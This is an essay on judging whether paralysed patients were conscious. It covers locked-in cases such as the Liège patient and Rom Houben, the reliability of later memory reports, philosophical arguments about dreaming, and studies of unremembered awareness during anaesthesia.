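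Paralysis that begins outside the brain would provide a cleaner test. *Neuroscience of consciousness in the locked‐in syndrome* (Maciejewicz, 2022) lists two such causes, Guillain–Barré syndrome and the bite of the krait, a venomous Asian snake. If a patient recovered from either and accurately described the days of total paralysis, the case would nearly repeat the volunteers' experiments. Doctors recorded no such description from the 60-year-old man with Guillain–Barré syndrome.

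Doctors who recognise that a patient is conscious may still not know what the patient thinks. In Discover's *Vital Signs*, a physician describes questioning a locked-in woman, called Andrea in the article, who answered yes by putting out her tongue. She became agitated, and he guessed wrong several times before he thought he understood. He suggested to her that she still wanted to die if she would never improve, but that she expected intensive therapy and a full recovery now that doctors knew she was conscious. She put her tongue out once. Her answer is good evidence that she was conscious, but weaker evidence that she held every part of this view, because the physician worded it and she could only accept or reject it.

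### The man in Liège

In 1992 a man of about 21 suffered a severe brain injury in a car accident. He left intensive care after 24 days with a diagnosis of "coma vigil", an old term for the vegetative state. Six weeks after the accident a nurse wrote that he had moved his right hand on command. His doctors did not change the diagnosis, and nobody reported such a movement again. In a neurological examination at nine months, he opened his eyes but did not respond reproducibly to commands, and the examiner called his condition irreversible.

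He then spent almost two decades in a nursing home without physiotherapy, speech therapy or occupational therapy. His family had withdrawn from his care. His roommate's relatives thought that the patient was conscious and eventually intervened, and the patient's general practitioner referred him to the university hospital in Liège.

Vanhaudenhuyse and colleagues examined him seven times in one week with the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised. He followed simple commands such as closing his eyes or lifting his thumb every time. In two consecutive sessions he also answered simple questions accurately, first with "yes" and "no" cards and then with a buzzer. In three other sessions he clearly tried to answer, but his answers were not reliable. The best method was placing the two cards one above the other and watching where he looked. The team changed his diagnosis to incomplete locked-in syndrome, partly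 because his scans showed damage to the brainstem and nearly normal activity in the cortex.

The examinations leave little doubt that he was conscious during that week. Vanhaudenhuyse and colleagues go further and write that staff had misdiagnosed him "all these years when he was in fact fully conscious". They later acknowledge that he may have recovered slowly, with no expert there to assess his progress. These statements are hard to reconcile, and the second is better supported.

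The nurse's note is the only direct evidence from the early period. If she was right, he could understand and obey a command six weeks after the accident. But a single movement can coincide with a request by chance, and awareness after a severe injury often comes and goes. The examiner at nine months did not see him follow commands. Twenty years later he followed them in all seven sessions, and if he had had the same abilities at nine months, a competent examiner should have noticed. Either the examination was poor or he improved afterwards. If he improved, he may have regained consciousness, or he may have been conscious all along and regained only enough movement to show it.

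His scans do not settle this either. The brainstem damage presumably dates from the accident and helps explain why he could barely move, but it was in the midbrain, where damage often accompanied impaired consciousness in the Salzburg series. The nearly normal activity in his cortex at 41 does not show how his cortex was working at 21.

He correctly picked out the names of his roommate and his roommate's mother. He could hardly have known them before the accident, so he must have learned them while staff thought him unconscious, probably by hearing people talk in his room. But this could have happened in the last few months before the referral, so it does not show that he was aware in 1993 or 2000. He could not give his age, the date or the season, but Vanhaudenhuyse and colleagues suggest that a man with no calendar and little news of the outside world might not know these things even if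 his thinking was intact.

The claim that he was conscious for 20 years is inferred from what he can do now. It assumes that he could already do the same things at the beginning, which is a weak assumption because patients often recover gradually from brain injury. Haendel's claim rests on his memories of particular events that happened while he could not move, such as conversations between his doctors. It does not require his abilities to have stayed the same, but it does depend on his having remembered and dated those events correctly.

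The two methods can give very different answers, as Pistorius's case shows. He fell ill in 1988, and his memoir describes awareness returning gradually several years into the illness. By the time his carers had him assessed in 2001, he could communicate by choosing symbols. Anyone reasoning backwards from that assessment might have concluded that he had been conscious since 1988. If his memoir is right, the early diagnosis may have been correct, but nobody noticed when he regained awareness.

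Either doctors failed to notice in the first weeks that the man in Liège was conscious, or he regained consciousness years later and nobody re-examined him. Regular examinations would have helped in either case, and a referral in 1995 could have let him communicate for many more years.

### The messages attributed to Rom Houben

Rom Houben's case differs from the earlier ones, in which the patients controlled their own signals. Doctors had considered Houben, a Belgian who had survived a car accident, vegetative for 23 years. In 2006 the neurologist Steven Laureys, who later took part in the study of the man in Liège, concluded that Houben was conscious. In November 2009 the German magazine *Der Spiegel* published statements that Houben had apparently typed about his experience, and the story spread around the world.

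Houben typed by facilitated communication. As ABC News' *Words of Man Thought to be 'Vegetable' Were False* describes it, an assistant holds the paralysed person's hand over a keyboard and waits for slight movements that indicate a letter. According to the Arizona Daily Star, Houben's speech therapist said she could feel his hand guiding hers. Laureys said he had not prescribed the method and that the family and other doctors had brought in the therapist. A simple early test had seemed to show that the words were Houben's.

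The fluency of a message does not show whether the patient or the facilitator wrote it, because the facilitator can write equally fluent ones. An examiner can test this by giving the patient information that the facilitator does not have. If the patient is typing, that information should appear in the message.

Laureys and his team tested three patients. He told the broadcaster KPBS (2010) that the researchers showed each patient an object or spoke a word while the facilitator was out of the room, and the facilitator then returned to help the patient answer. Two of the three patients failed. Houben, one of the two, could not identify an apple. He typed none of the 15 objects and words correctly, according to the *Spiegel* report quoted in Respectful Insolence's *Update on the case of “Coma Man” Rom Houben* (2010). The researchers also found that he lacked the strength and control in his right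 arm to operate the keyboard.

A separate group of Belgian sceptics, SKEPP, tested him on 4 February 2010 at the request of the institution where he lived. They obtained intelligible and sometimes elaborate answers to simple questions, but reported that his answers were "all completely wrong" when the facilitator did not know the questions (statement printed by Respectful Insolence, 2010). He also typed with his eyes closed most of the time. The institution's staff told the group that they had tried for two years without success to set up a code based on tiny movements of his eyes or any other body part (Center for Inquiry, 2010).

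The contrast between the answers matters more than the failures. A conscious patient might fail to name an apple because of poor vision, damaged language or a bad memory, but those problems would not disappear whenever the facilitator knew the question. The facilitator was most likely choosing the letters, and the *Spiegel* report assumes that she did so without realising it. A facilitator can guide a patient's hand while sincerely feeling that the patient is guiding hers.

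After the test, the messages could no longer be used as evidence, including everything *Der Spiegel* had printed about what Houben remembered. But the test did not show that he was unconscious. ABC News reports that his doctors still thought, based on his brain scans, that the vegetative diagnosis was wrong, and the scans had never depended on the typing. Much of the public had probably merged the claim that he was conscious with the claim that he had written the messages, so when the second was discredited, the first seemed to be as well.

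Tests like this are needed most when a patient cannot signal without someone else's help. Haendel can now speak, so nobody doubts that his account is his own. The man in Liège looked at cards and pressed a buzzer, and his examiners had to judge where he was looking, but nobody moved his hand. In Houben's case, the person who physically controlled the output wanted him to communicate. His staff's attempts had failed for two years, which should have made everyone more suspicious when complete sentences suddenly appeared.

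### Who lives to report

Retrospective reports of unrecognised consciousness come only from people who survived, regained some ability to communicate and were asked about their experience. The survey of 44 people has the same limitation. Patients whom doctors never recognise as conscious do not join an association for locked-in syndrome, so the survey could not include the longest delays in recognition.

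Many patients die before they can be surveyed. ALIS reports that 76 per cent die within the first year when the cause is vascular and 41 per cent when it is not, and that 87 per cent of the deaths occur in the first four months. Bruno and colleagues trace very similar figures to a review published in 1986, so survival may be better now. Still, the average delay in the 2002 survey, about two and a half months, falls within the period when most deaths occurred, so some patients probably died before anyone recognised that they were conscious.

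Survivors are also younger. In the ALIS database, Bruno and colleagues found an average age at onset of 43 among survivors and 52 among those who had died. Younger patients may receive more intensive treatment and have more persistent visitors, which makes it more likely that someone notices a movement. The diagnosis can also affect survival. Staff who believe that a patient is conscious have more reason to treat infections and provide rehabilitation, and a family who believe that the patient is unconscious may agree to stop treatment.

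Published accounts are biased in both directions. They overrepresent long delays, because people with dramatic stories are more likely to write a memoir or attract a journalist than people whose doctors recognised within a week that they were conscious. They also overrepresent rich memories, because people who recover but remember nothing of the period have little to write about. Other delays are never reported because the patient died early or remained paralysed. The size of these effects is unknown, so the accounts cannot be adjusted to estimate how common long delays are.

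Selection also affects what survivors say about their lives. In the 2002 survey, 47.5 per cent reported a good mood and 12.5 per cent felt depressed. These answers deserve to be taken seriously, especially since Bruno and colleagues found that almost 60 per cent of more than 750 health workers thought locked-in syndrome was worse than the vegetative or minimally conscious state. But ALIS also reports that 10 per cent of 42 recorded deaths followed the patient's refusal of artificial food and fluids, so some patients who found the condition unbearable may be missing from the survey.

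Patients who never regain any means of communication may differ from survivors in their level of consciousness. *Disorder of consciousness rather than complete Locked-In Syndrome* describes two men with advanced ALS who had lost all means of communication three and nine months before the first recording. One had used an eye-tracking system until his eye movements became too weak. The other had kept a reliable yes-or-no code for years. Their doctors at first suspected that both were completely locked in, which would have fitted the usual picture of ALS, but the researchers concluded that both had a disorder of consciousness. Neither man could confirm or dispute that conclusion, but if it is right, survivors' accounts would be a misleading guide to their condition.

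Haendel's case proves that a person can be conscious for months while doctors dismiss his movements, and the other cases make it very likely that this can last for years. To estimate how often it happens, researchers would need to follow every patient who became unresponsive, including those who died or never moved again, and to have evidence of consciousness that did not depend on recovery.

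## What a later report shows about an earlier time

Staff could check some of what Jake Haendel remembered from his months of paralysis, which is possible for few retrospective reports. A person who regains speech and describes having been awake may be right, wrong about when it happened, or sincerely remembering something that never happened. How much a report proves depends on what had to go right for the person to give it, and on what else could have led them to say the same thing.

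### From experience to report

A report is the last of five steps. The person has an experience, the brain encodes it as a memory, the memory lasts until the person can communicate again, the person retrieves it, and the person expresses it in a form that someone else understands.

Illness or a sedative can disrupt the encoding of memories but leave some experience intact. Some surgical patients answer commands during an operation and later remember nothing of it. *Reporting dream experience* (Windt, 2013) cites a study in which people with amnesia described the images they saw while falling asleep, which were similar to those of healthy people. Presumably they could do so because the researchers asked soon enough, and a few hours later they might have been unable to.

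A memory can also fade before anyone asks about it. People forget most of their dreams, and Johnson (2009), in *Forgetting Dreams*, mentions people who say they never dream. Psychologists answer that these people do dream but don't remember it. Sometimes people forget only part of an experience. In another study that Windt cites, in more than a third of the reports after waking from non-REM sleep, sleepers said they had been dreaming but could no longer recall the content. A patient might likewise remember having been awake but nothing that happened.

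People's reports depend on how they are questioned. When researchers asked about emotions line by line, people reported ten times as many in their dreams as when they described the dreams freely. The questions may have brought back real memories, but they may also have encouraged people to supply an emotion wherever one seemed to fit.

Finally, a patient may remember an event well but be unable to convey it. Someone who can only answer yes or no needs an interviewer who thinks of the right question. Others may keep quiet because the memory is shameful or they expect nobody to believe them.

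A detailed and accurate report is strong evidence of consciousness because it would be unlikely unless every link had held. A missing report shows only that at least one link failed, possibly after the experience. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four links after the experience holds 80 per cent of the time. Only about 41 per cent of conscious patients could then describe anything later. If a doctor thought a patient equally likely to have been conscious or unconscious, and the patient later reported nothing, the probability of consciousness would fall only from 50 to about 37 per cent.

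### From the report back to the experience

Suppose a patient recalls a nurse complaining that her car had failed its inspection. Anyone who takes this as proof of consciousness during the paralysis is relying on an argument of this form:

1. The patient describes an event, E.
2. E happened at time t, when the patient had no output.
3. The patient could not have guessed E or learned of it at another time.
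4. Explicit recall of E requires that the patient experienced E.
5. Therefore the patient was conscious at time t.

To show that a patient was conscious at an earlier time, a later description of events has to come from the patient, and Rom Houben's typed messages probably did not come from him. The description also has to be specific. "The nurses talked about my scan" is weak evidence because it would be true on almost any ward. "I was awake the whole time" is weaker still because it is a general judgement that describes no event.

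Windt uses the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's work on colour in dreams to show how far such judgements can differ from particular memories. Between about 1930 and 1960 most people believed that dreams had little colour, and in the 1960s that opinion reversed. Yet in the one study of individual dream reports from the 1940s, colour words were about as common as in later reports. People's opinions about their dreams had apparently changed while the dreams stayed much the same. Similarly, patients may accurately report what they heard but misjudge how long they were aware.

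The date of a remembered event should come from a source other than the patient's memory, because someone who lies still for weeks, perhaps without a clock or window in view, can easily lose track of the days. A ward chart, a visitor's diary or a television schedule can supply the date if the event happened only once. A memory of being washed in the morning, for example, could come from any morning. The records must also show that the patient had no output at the time, or the memory may come from the days before the paralysis was complete.

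The hardest thing to show is often that the patient could not have learned of the event some other way. A relative may have told the patient about it after the recovery. Or the nurse may have complained about her car again a week later, at the same bedside. A patient who heard only the later complaint was conscious during the paralysis, but not at the time on the chart.

An honest patient can still make this kind of error. People partly rebuild a memory each time they recall it, and can fill the gaps with things they have since heard or assumed. After listening to a family's account, a patient may picture the scene so clearly that it seems like a memory. Emmett (1978), in *Oneiric experiences*, describes a similar possibility for dreams, in which a person has confused waking thoughts about something that never occurred and feels that they are remembering it.

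The fourth premise is open to a different objection, because the brain can register information that the person never experiences. People sometimes react to words or pictures that they did not consciously notice. A sceptic could therefore suggest that the patient's brain stored the nurse's complaint while the patient was unconscious, and that the complaint became a conscious memory only after the patient woke.

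This objection works well against weak evidence, such as a feeling that the nurse's voice is familiar. But if the patient can recount the conversation in order, along with what it meant and how they reacted, the brain would have had to do nearly everything that listening involves while unconscious. That is much less plausible, although the report alone cannot rule it out. The patient might also have added the reaction later, so the remembered words are better evidence than the remembered feelings.

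### How much five correct details are worth

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. In its odds form, it is:

**odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio**

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Evidence that is equally likely either way has a ratio of one and does not change the probability of the claim.

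The numbers in this example are illustrative. Before a patient says anything, doctors think there is a 10 per cent chance (odds of 1 to 9) that the patient experienced events in the room on a certain day. The patient then describes five details of that day, and staff confirm all five. A patient who had experienced nothing would have a 0.2 chance of getting each detail right, by guessing it or learning it afterwards. If those chances are independent, the probability of getting all five right is 0.2⁵, or 0.00032.

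A patient who experienced the events might still forget some of them, so let the probability that such a patient gets all five details right be 0.5. The likelihood ratio is 0.5 divided by 0.00032, about 1,560. Multiplying the initial odds by this gives about 174 to 1, so the probability that the patient was conscious rises from 10 to more than 99 per cent.

Now suppose that the patient's sister was there all day. There is a 0.2 chance that she has told the patient the whole story, and the patient has no other way of learning or guessing any of it. Each detail still has a 0.2 chance of being right without any experience, but the details are no longer independent. If the sister has told the story, the patient knows all five, so the probability of five correct details without experience is 0.2, which is 625 times higher than before.

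The sister's story would also help a patient who had been conscious but had forgotten something, so the probability that a conscious patient would give this report rises from 0.5 to 0.6. The likelihood ratio is then 0.6 divided by 0.2, or 3, and the probability that the patient was conscious rises from 10 to only 25 per cent. A sixth or seventh detail from the same story would not raise it further, because the sister could have supplied that too.

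If the patient reported a detail that she did not know, or disagreed with her and the ward records showed that the patient was right, that would be strong evidence that the account did not come from her. If the patient repeats one of her mistakes, the account probably did come from her. An interviewer can make these comparisons more easily by writing down the patient's account, errors included, before the family starts to discuss it.

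The errors matter because people can get some details right by chance. If a patient offers 50 details, each with a 0.2 chance of being correct even if the patient experienced nothing, about ten should be correct by chance. Five confirmed details would then be no evidence of consciousness, though they might look striking in a newspaper article that left out the other 45.

### Hallucinations during paralysis

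A patient may also remember experiences that do not match anything that happened in the room. *Hallucinations in Guillain-Barré Syndrome* describes a 76-year-old man who, in his first days in hospital, reported seeing cats in a large cage and people bringing lumber to his doctor. He soon became too weak to breathe on his own and spent six weeks in intensive care. When doctors removed his breathing tube, he said that a staff member had raped him. His account was highly implausible, and investigation did not support it.

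It was still right to investigate. A paralysed patient cannot resist an attack or call for help, and anyone who dismissed this man because he had seen cats would also have dismissed a patient who had both hallucinated and been attacked.

If the assault did not happen, his memory might have come from a hallucination during the paralysis, an intimate medical procedure that he misunderstood, or a dream as he came round. It might also have formed later. In each of the first three cases, he would have had some experience in intensive care, but the cases differ in when he had it and how it related to what was happening in the room.

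Such experiences are common in severe Guillain–Barré syndrome. Cochen and colleagues (2005) found altered mental states in 31 per cent of 139 patients with the disease and 16 per cent of 55 other patients in intensive care. Among the affected Guillain–Barré patients, 70 per cent had delusions, mostly paranoid, and 60 per cent had hallucinations, mostly visual. Nearly one in five of the whole Guillain–Barré group therefore had hallucinations. Some patients had the illusion that their body was tilting.

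*Patients' Dreams and Unreal Experiences During Intensive Care Unit (ICU) Hospitalization*, a review of this research, describes how Cochen and colleagues distinguished these experiences. Vivid dreams occur only during sleep and are unusually clear and elaborate. Illusions distort something that is really there, whereas hallucinations have no outside stimulus. A patient looking back may not be able to tell these experiences apart, because that requires knowing whether they were asleep and what was in the room.

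The symptoms began a median of nine days after the start of the disease and lasted a median of eight days. Patients on ventilators were more likely to have them. Many saw things as soon as they closed their eyes. In sleep recordings from 13 of the patients, the seven who hallucinated entered REM sleep, the stage with rapid eye movements and frequent dreams, after an average of 56 minutes, compared with 153 minutes for the other six. Cochen and colleagues concluded that the hallucinations were probably dreams intruding into waking life. The sample was small, but the abnormal sleep disappeared along with the symptoms, even while the patients were still in intensive care.

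Guillain–Barré syndrome is therefore less like a paralysing drug than its effect on the nerves suggests. *Altered mental status in "Guillain‐Barré syndrome"* distinguishes mental changes that are part of the disease from those caused by its effects on the rest of the body, such as disturbed metabolism. Hillyar and Nibber (2020), in *Psychiatric Sequelae of Guillain-Barré Syndrome*, warn that staff can mistake such symptoms for the confusion common in intensive care. A totally paralysed patient cannot report a hallucination, so staff may learn of it only weeks later.

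A hallucination is still an experience, so a patient who hallucinated cats while paralysed was conscious at the time. But there was no event that anyone else could have recorded, so the memory cannot be dated. The patient might have seen the cats on the ninth day of the illness or while waking up on the fortieth.

Occasionally a real event appears in the experience in a changed form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dreams and Dreaming* (2015) describes an alarm clock that becomes a siren in a dream, and a blood-pressure cuff inflated on a sleeper's leg that leads to a dream of wearing strange shoes. If a patient remembered a siren and the ward had a record of a rare alarm, the alarm might date the experience even though the patient had misunderstood it. The match would have to be close, because an intensive care unit has many alarms and almost any dream could be made to fit one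 of them.

Confidence is a poor guide to whether a remembered event was real. People with the sleep disorder narcolepsy sometimes mistake a dream for a real event and believe for days or weeks that it happened. Some have acted on such beliefs, occasionally with legal consequences.

### The dispute over dreams

Philosophers have debated whether a person can seem to remember an experience they never had, mostly when discussing dreams. A sleeper describes a dream only after waking, and nobody else can observe it.

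The American philosopher Norman Malcolm argued in his book *Dreaming* (1959) that telling a dream does not verify an experience during sleep. He followed Ludwig Wittgenstein in holding that the meaning of a concept depends on the criteria people use to apply it. Malcolm thought the only criterion for dreaming is that a person tells a dream after waking. In *The concept of dreaming*, Chappell (1963) identifies the most paradoxical consequence of this view, that it makes no sense to think of a dream as a separate occurrence that the waking impression might or might not match.

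Malcolm also thought that being sound asleep logically excludes being conscious. He argued that having certain thoughts and feelings in a dream does not mean having them while asleep, just as a man who climbs a mountain in a dream has not climbed one in his sleep. He rejected brain and eye recordings as evidence because he believed researchers who used them had replaced the ordinary concept of dreaming with a new one.

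He did not apply this argument to memories of waking life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he accepted that independent observations can, at least in principle, verify an ordinary statement such as "I felt afraid". But a totally paralysed patient shows no more behaviour than a sleeper. If lack of behaviour alone made dream reports unverifiable, patients' reports of what they experienced while totally paralysed would be unverifiable too.

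Hilary Putnam replied in 1962 that Malcolm had the wrong theory of meaning. A sentence can be meaningful without a criterion that proves it, as long as people can use it coherently with other sentences and paraphrase it. He also doubted that Malcolm had found any logical connection between dreams and waking impressions. Someone compiling a dictionary would notice that paediatricians are doctors, but would find no such connection in the word "dream".

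Putnam then explained that if we assume dreams happen at particular times, we can look for evidence about them in correlations between what people report and what their eyes, muscles and brains did as they slept. No single correlation has to define dreaming. Doctors can use the same reasoning to combine a patient's memories with an EEG and a ward chart, none of which would be conclusive alone.

Daniel Dennett raised a more difficult problem in his 1976 article *Are Dreams Experiences?*. He agreed that whether dreams are experiences is an empirical question, but argued that what people remember cannot answer it. On his "cassette theory", the sleeping brain composes a story unconsciously and loads it into memory on waking, as if inserting a recording. The person then remembers a dream they never experienced, and is as sure of having dreamed as someone who did experience one.

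The French scholar Alfred Maury had suggested something similar in 1861. He had a long dream about the French Revolution that ended with his execution by guillotine, and woke to find that his headboard had fallen on his neck. The dream seemed to lead up to an accident he could not have foreseen, so he proposed that his mind had produced all of it in the instant of waking. But he might already have been dreaming about the Revolution when the headboard fell, and he may have made the story more orderly as he remembered it.

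Lucid dreams, in which people know that they are dreaming, provide evidence from the time of the dream itself. Before going to sleep, people agree with researchers on a signal, such as looking right, left, right and left again, and they make it once they realise they are dreaming. Electrodes near the eyes record the movement. Most other muscles are limp in REM sleep, so lucid dreamers, like people with classic locked-in syndrome, rely mainly on their eyes to communicate.

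Lucid dreamers have also responded to sounds researchers played. When researchers used eye signals to time actions in lucid dreams, some actions took slightly longer than they do when awake. These findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that the whole dream appears at waking. But lucid dreams are unusual and may occur in a state partway between sleep and wakefulness. Researchers also use the dreamer's later description to confirm that an eye movement was a deliberate signal.

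Windt accepts that experiments cannot conclusively refute the cassette theory, because a determined sceptic can attribute any brain activity or movement to the unconscious composition of the story. Even brain scanning depends on reports. One team trained a program to predict from brain scans what three people had seen as they fell asleep. It was right about 60 per cent of the time, but the team could score its predictions only against what the three people told them.

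Windt defends trusting dream reports on the grounds that experiences during sleep best explain the evidence. If people have such experiences, we would expect them to describe them on waking, and we would expect brain activity in sleep to resemble the activity that accompanies similar experiences in waking life. Dennett's theory involves fewer processes during sleep, but Windt argues that it requires a special way of forming memories that isn't needed in waking life. On Dennett's theory, it is also puzzling that some people stop dreaming after a brain injury without losing their memory.

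This defence is convincing, but it applies to reports collected under good conditions, ideally as soon as the person wakes. Paralysed patients may be unable to report anything for months. Unlike most dreamers, though, they can report real events that other people can confirm. To explain away an accurate memory of a conversation, a version of Dennett's theory would need the brain to record the conversation without experience and later produce a false memory of having listened to it. The theory would also have to explain how volunteers answered questions by hand while paralysed.

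### When a report settles whether, when and what

A report can show that a patient was conscious without showing when. The evidence is strong if the patient gives specific, correct details that they are very unlikely to have guessed or learned later. The report also shows when the patient was conscious if one of those details comes from a reliably dated event that happened only once. How much it shows about what the patient experienced depends on what others can check. For example, a nurse can confirm that she said the words the patient remembers, but nobody can confirm that the patient found them funny.

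| What the patient reports | Was the patient conscious? | When? | What was the experience of? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nurse's remark, made once and never repeated to the patient | Very probably | During the remark | The remark, as far as the nurse can confirm it |
| Being washed by staff | Possibly | Unknown | Perhaps the washing, but anyone could guess it |
| A vivid scene that never happened | Probably, unless the memory formed later | Unknown without a link to a dated event | A dream, a hallucination or a misunderstood event |
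| Having been awake throughout | Possibly | The patient's own estimate | Unknown |
| Nothing | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Even an excellent memory of an event is evidence of consciousness only at the time of that event. If a patient accurately recalls one conversation from the tenth day and another from the thirtieth, the patient was very probably conscious during both. The patient may also have been conscious on many of the days between, but the two memories do not show that, because a patient who slept or drifted in and out of awareness during those days could give the same report.

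The most dramatic moments are often poor tests of awareness because families retell them. The 60-year-old man with Guillain–Barré syndrome might have recalled hearing, on the fifth day, that he would probably die, but his relatives had heard the same prediction and would have had good reason to tell him about it after he recovered. A memory of a nurse complaining about her car that afternoon, confirmed by the nurse, would have been much stronger evidence that he was awake.

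## Awareness that is not remembered

When a patient later reports having experienced nothing during a paralysing illness, doctors can rarely tell whether the patient was unaware or has forgotten. Surgery under a paralysing drug offers a way to test this, because the anaesthetic is sometimes too weak to keep the patient unconscious. If a cuff keeps the paralysing drug out of one forearm, a patient who is awake can squeeze that hand on request. A few hours later, researchers can ask the patient what he or she remembers.

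Later reports can miss awareness under anaesthesia, because many anaesthetic drugs stop new memories from forming at doses too low to make a person unconscious.

### Hand signals during operations

The British anaesthetist Michael Tunstall introduced the isolated forearm technique in 1977 to find out whether women were awake during caesarean sections. Anaesthetists gave these women light doses until the delivery because the drugs also reach the baby. *Isolated forearm technique* (Linassi, Zanatta and colleagues, 2018) tabulates the results Tunstall published in 1979, in which 23 of 32 women responded, 22 of them only in roughly the first ten minutes. Tunstall called being awake without later recall "amnesic wakefulness", according to Byers and Muir (1997).

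King, Ashley and colleagues (1993), in *Adequacy of General Anesthesia for Cesarean Section*, studied 30 women. Once each woman's eyelash reflex had gone, a recording played through her headphones every minute for ten minutes. It told her to flex her fingers if she could hear, and to make a fist or squeeze the investigator's hand if she felt pain. It also gave her six words to remember and asked her to make certain gestures in a later interview. When the surgeon cut the skin, 29 of the 30 women signalled that they could hear and 24 signalled pain. The figures fell to 23 and 19 a minute later, and to 6 and 2 a minute after that. In interviews in the recovery room and again the next day, no woman remembered any part of the operation or any of the six words, and none made the gestures.

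The two signals were rather alike, since making a fist involves flexing the fingers. A person may also clench a hand involuntarily when cut, so some of the 29 may have been reacting to the incision and not to the recording. King and colleagues were also testing a particularly light anaesthetic, so their figures are a poor guide to ordinary surgery.

Sanders and colleagues (2017), in *Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation*, tested 260 adults in routine practice at six hospitals. They asked the patients to squeeze a hand just after the anaesthetist had put a breathing tube into the windpipe, a strong stimulus. Twelve patients (4.6 per cent) responded, and five of them squeezed again to report pain. Half of the responders showed signs of a stress reaction, compared with 2.4 per cent of the others. None of the 253 patients questioned later remembered anything from the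 operation. Bonhomme, Staquet and colleagues (2019), in *General Anesthesia*, explain that Sanders and colleagues considered their figure conservative because they had not counted unclear responses and did not go on testing during the rest of the operation.

The responders were on average twelve years younger than the others, so the next study tested young adults. In *Connected consciousness after tracheal intubation in young adults*, Lennertz, Pryor and colleagues (2022) found that 37 of 338 people aged 18 to 40 (11 per cent) responded, including 13 per cent of the women and 6 per cent of the men. Responses were less common when the anaesthetist kept giving anaesthetic between the first injection and inserting the tube, which suggests that some patients were waking as a single dose wore off. According to the news site Medical Brief, about half of the 37 indicated pain. Scimex's *During general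 anaesthesia, 1 in 10 people may be ‘conscious’ following intubation* reports that nobody remembered the commands, although one participant clearly recalled the surgery.

Linassi and colleagues pooled 22 studies with 1,131 patients and found that 393 (34.8 per cent) had responded at some point. This too is a poor estimate for ordinary surgery, because many of the studies were of caesarean sections or used deliberately light anaesthesia, the results varied enormously between studies, and Linassi and colleagues rated the overall quality as low. The figures of 4.6 and 11 per cent are better estimates for ordinary surgery, but only for the moments after intubation.

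### How often patients remember

The largest count of remembered awareness comes from the Fifth National Audit Project (NAP5), which covered the United Kingdom and Ireland and published its findings in 2014. Coordinators at about 370 centres collected every new case in which a patient told staff, without being asked, that they had been aware under general anaesthesia. Jaideep Pandit, an Oxford anaesthetist who worked on the audit, gives its results in the abstracts of *The 9th International Symposium on Memory and Awareness in Anesthesia (MAA9)*. Patients reported awareness about once in every 19,000 general anaesthetics in the UK, and once in every 8,000 when they had received a paralysing drug.

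Researchers who question patients directly find many more cases. They generally use the Brice interview. According to a tutorial from WFSA, the world federation of anaesthetists' societies, the interviewer asks for the last thing the patient remembers before going to sleep, the first thing on waking, any dreams or other experiences in between, and the worst thing about the operation. In another of the symposium abstracts, the American anaesthetist Karen Domino puts the rate found by repeated structured interviews at 1 to 2 in 1,000.

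The forearm studies give far higher rates than either method:

| Rate of recalled awareness | Sanders and colleagues' response rate (4.6%) is higher by | Lennertz and colleagues' response rate (11%) is higher by |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interviews: 1 to 2 in 1,000 | 23 to 46 times | 55 to 109 times |
| Unprompted reports, paralysed patients: 1 in 8,000 | about 370 times | about 880 times |
| Unprompted reports, all patients: 1 in 19,000 | about 880 times | about 2,100 times |

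Much of the gap between the forearm studies and NAP5 comes from different ways of asking about memory, since interviews find recall roughly 20 to 40 times as often as NAP5 did. The larger ratios therefore don't measure the proportion of experiences that patients forget. Patients may stay silent because the episode seemed trivial or was too distressing to bring up, and some realise only days or weeks later that they were aware. Pandit also suggests that the interview may overestimate awareness if patients mistake a memory of waking up for one of the operation.

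The groups of patients differ too. Every patient in the forearm studies had received a paralysing drug, while only 46 per cent of those in NAP5's UK population had. Lennertz and colleagues tested only young adults. Recall also varies widely with the kind of surgery. A second WFSA tutorial gives NAP5's figure for caesarean section under general anaesthesia as 1 in 670. *Is hyperlipidemia a potential protective factor against intraoperative awareness in cardiac surgery?* reports confirmed awareness in 46 (2.5 per cent) of the 1,874 heart patients interviewed.

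A forearm test just after intubation also covers only a few minutes, whereas a memory can come from any part of the operation. The forearm studies would presumably have found more responses if they had gone on testing. But hearing a request to squeeze may rouse a patient who would otherwise have stayed asleep.

Comparing hand responses and recall in the same patients avoids most of these problems. Linassi and colleagues list the groups in which researchers recorded both, 485 patients in all. Added together, 203 of them responded during the operation and 30 had explicit recall afterwards. Five of those 30 belonged to a group of 68 in which nobody had responded at all, so at most 25 of the 203 responders remembered anything. At least 88 per cent of the people who had answered with a hand could not later describe any of it. (The five are a reminder that the hand can miss awareness too.)

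### Emergency patients

Recall is more common among people whom doctors paralyse in an emergency to connect them to a ventilator. In the ED-AWARENESS study, Pappal and colleagues (2021) questioned 383 patients from one American emergency department after they had come off the ventilator, and 10 (2.6 per cent) had been aware while paralysed. Fuller and colleagues (2022) found 13 cases among 388 patients (3.4 per cent) in three emergency departments. Twelve of the 13 had received rocuronium, a long-acting paralysing drug.

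A likely reason is that paralysing drugs often outlast anaesthetics, as Halder, Juel and colleagues point out in *An experimental study of the effect of neuromuscular blockade on EEG-based measures*. If staff give one dose of each and then turn to saving the patient's life, the sedative may wear off while the patient still cannot move. The patient cannot ask for more, and staff may mistake the stillness for adequate sedation.

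These figures count only people who survived, recovered enough for an interview, and remembered. No comparable forearm study has measured how many other emergency patients were awake, but severe illness and sedation would not make these patients better at remembering than patients having planned surgery. Some of the reported memories may also be false, since hallucinations are common in intensive care.

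### What a forgotten squeeze means

Anaesthetists disagree about what patients experience when they squeeze a hand during an operation and later remember nothing. The most straightforward reading is that they were awake in the ordinary sense and then lost the memory. Russell (1989) calls this "conscious awareness with amnesia" and notes that, by definition, doctors cannot detect it after the operation, except perhaps by sophisticated psychological testing or hypnosis. The reported pain supports this reading. So does Tunstall's case, in which he kept a paralysed woman largely awake and conversed with her through her hand throughout her operation. It is hard to see what her experience would have lacked except being remembered later.

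Pandit has proposed a duller state, dysanaesthesia, in which sensation is separated from experience. The patient registers events but feels neutral about them and perhaps detached from them. His main evidence is how little patients do with the free hand. Live Science's *Strange New State of Consciousness Could Exist, Researcher Says* describes a study by Russell in which about a third of 34 patients moved their fingers when asked, but none did so spontaneously in response to the surgery. A person who was fully awake during surgery would surely use the free hand to try to attract attention.

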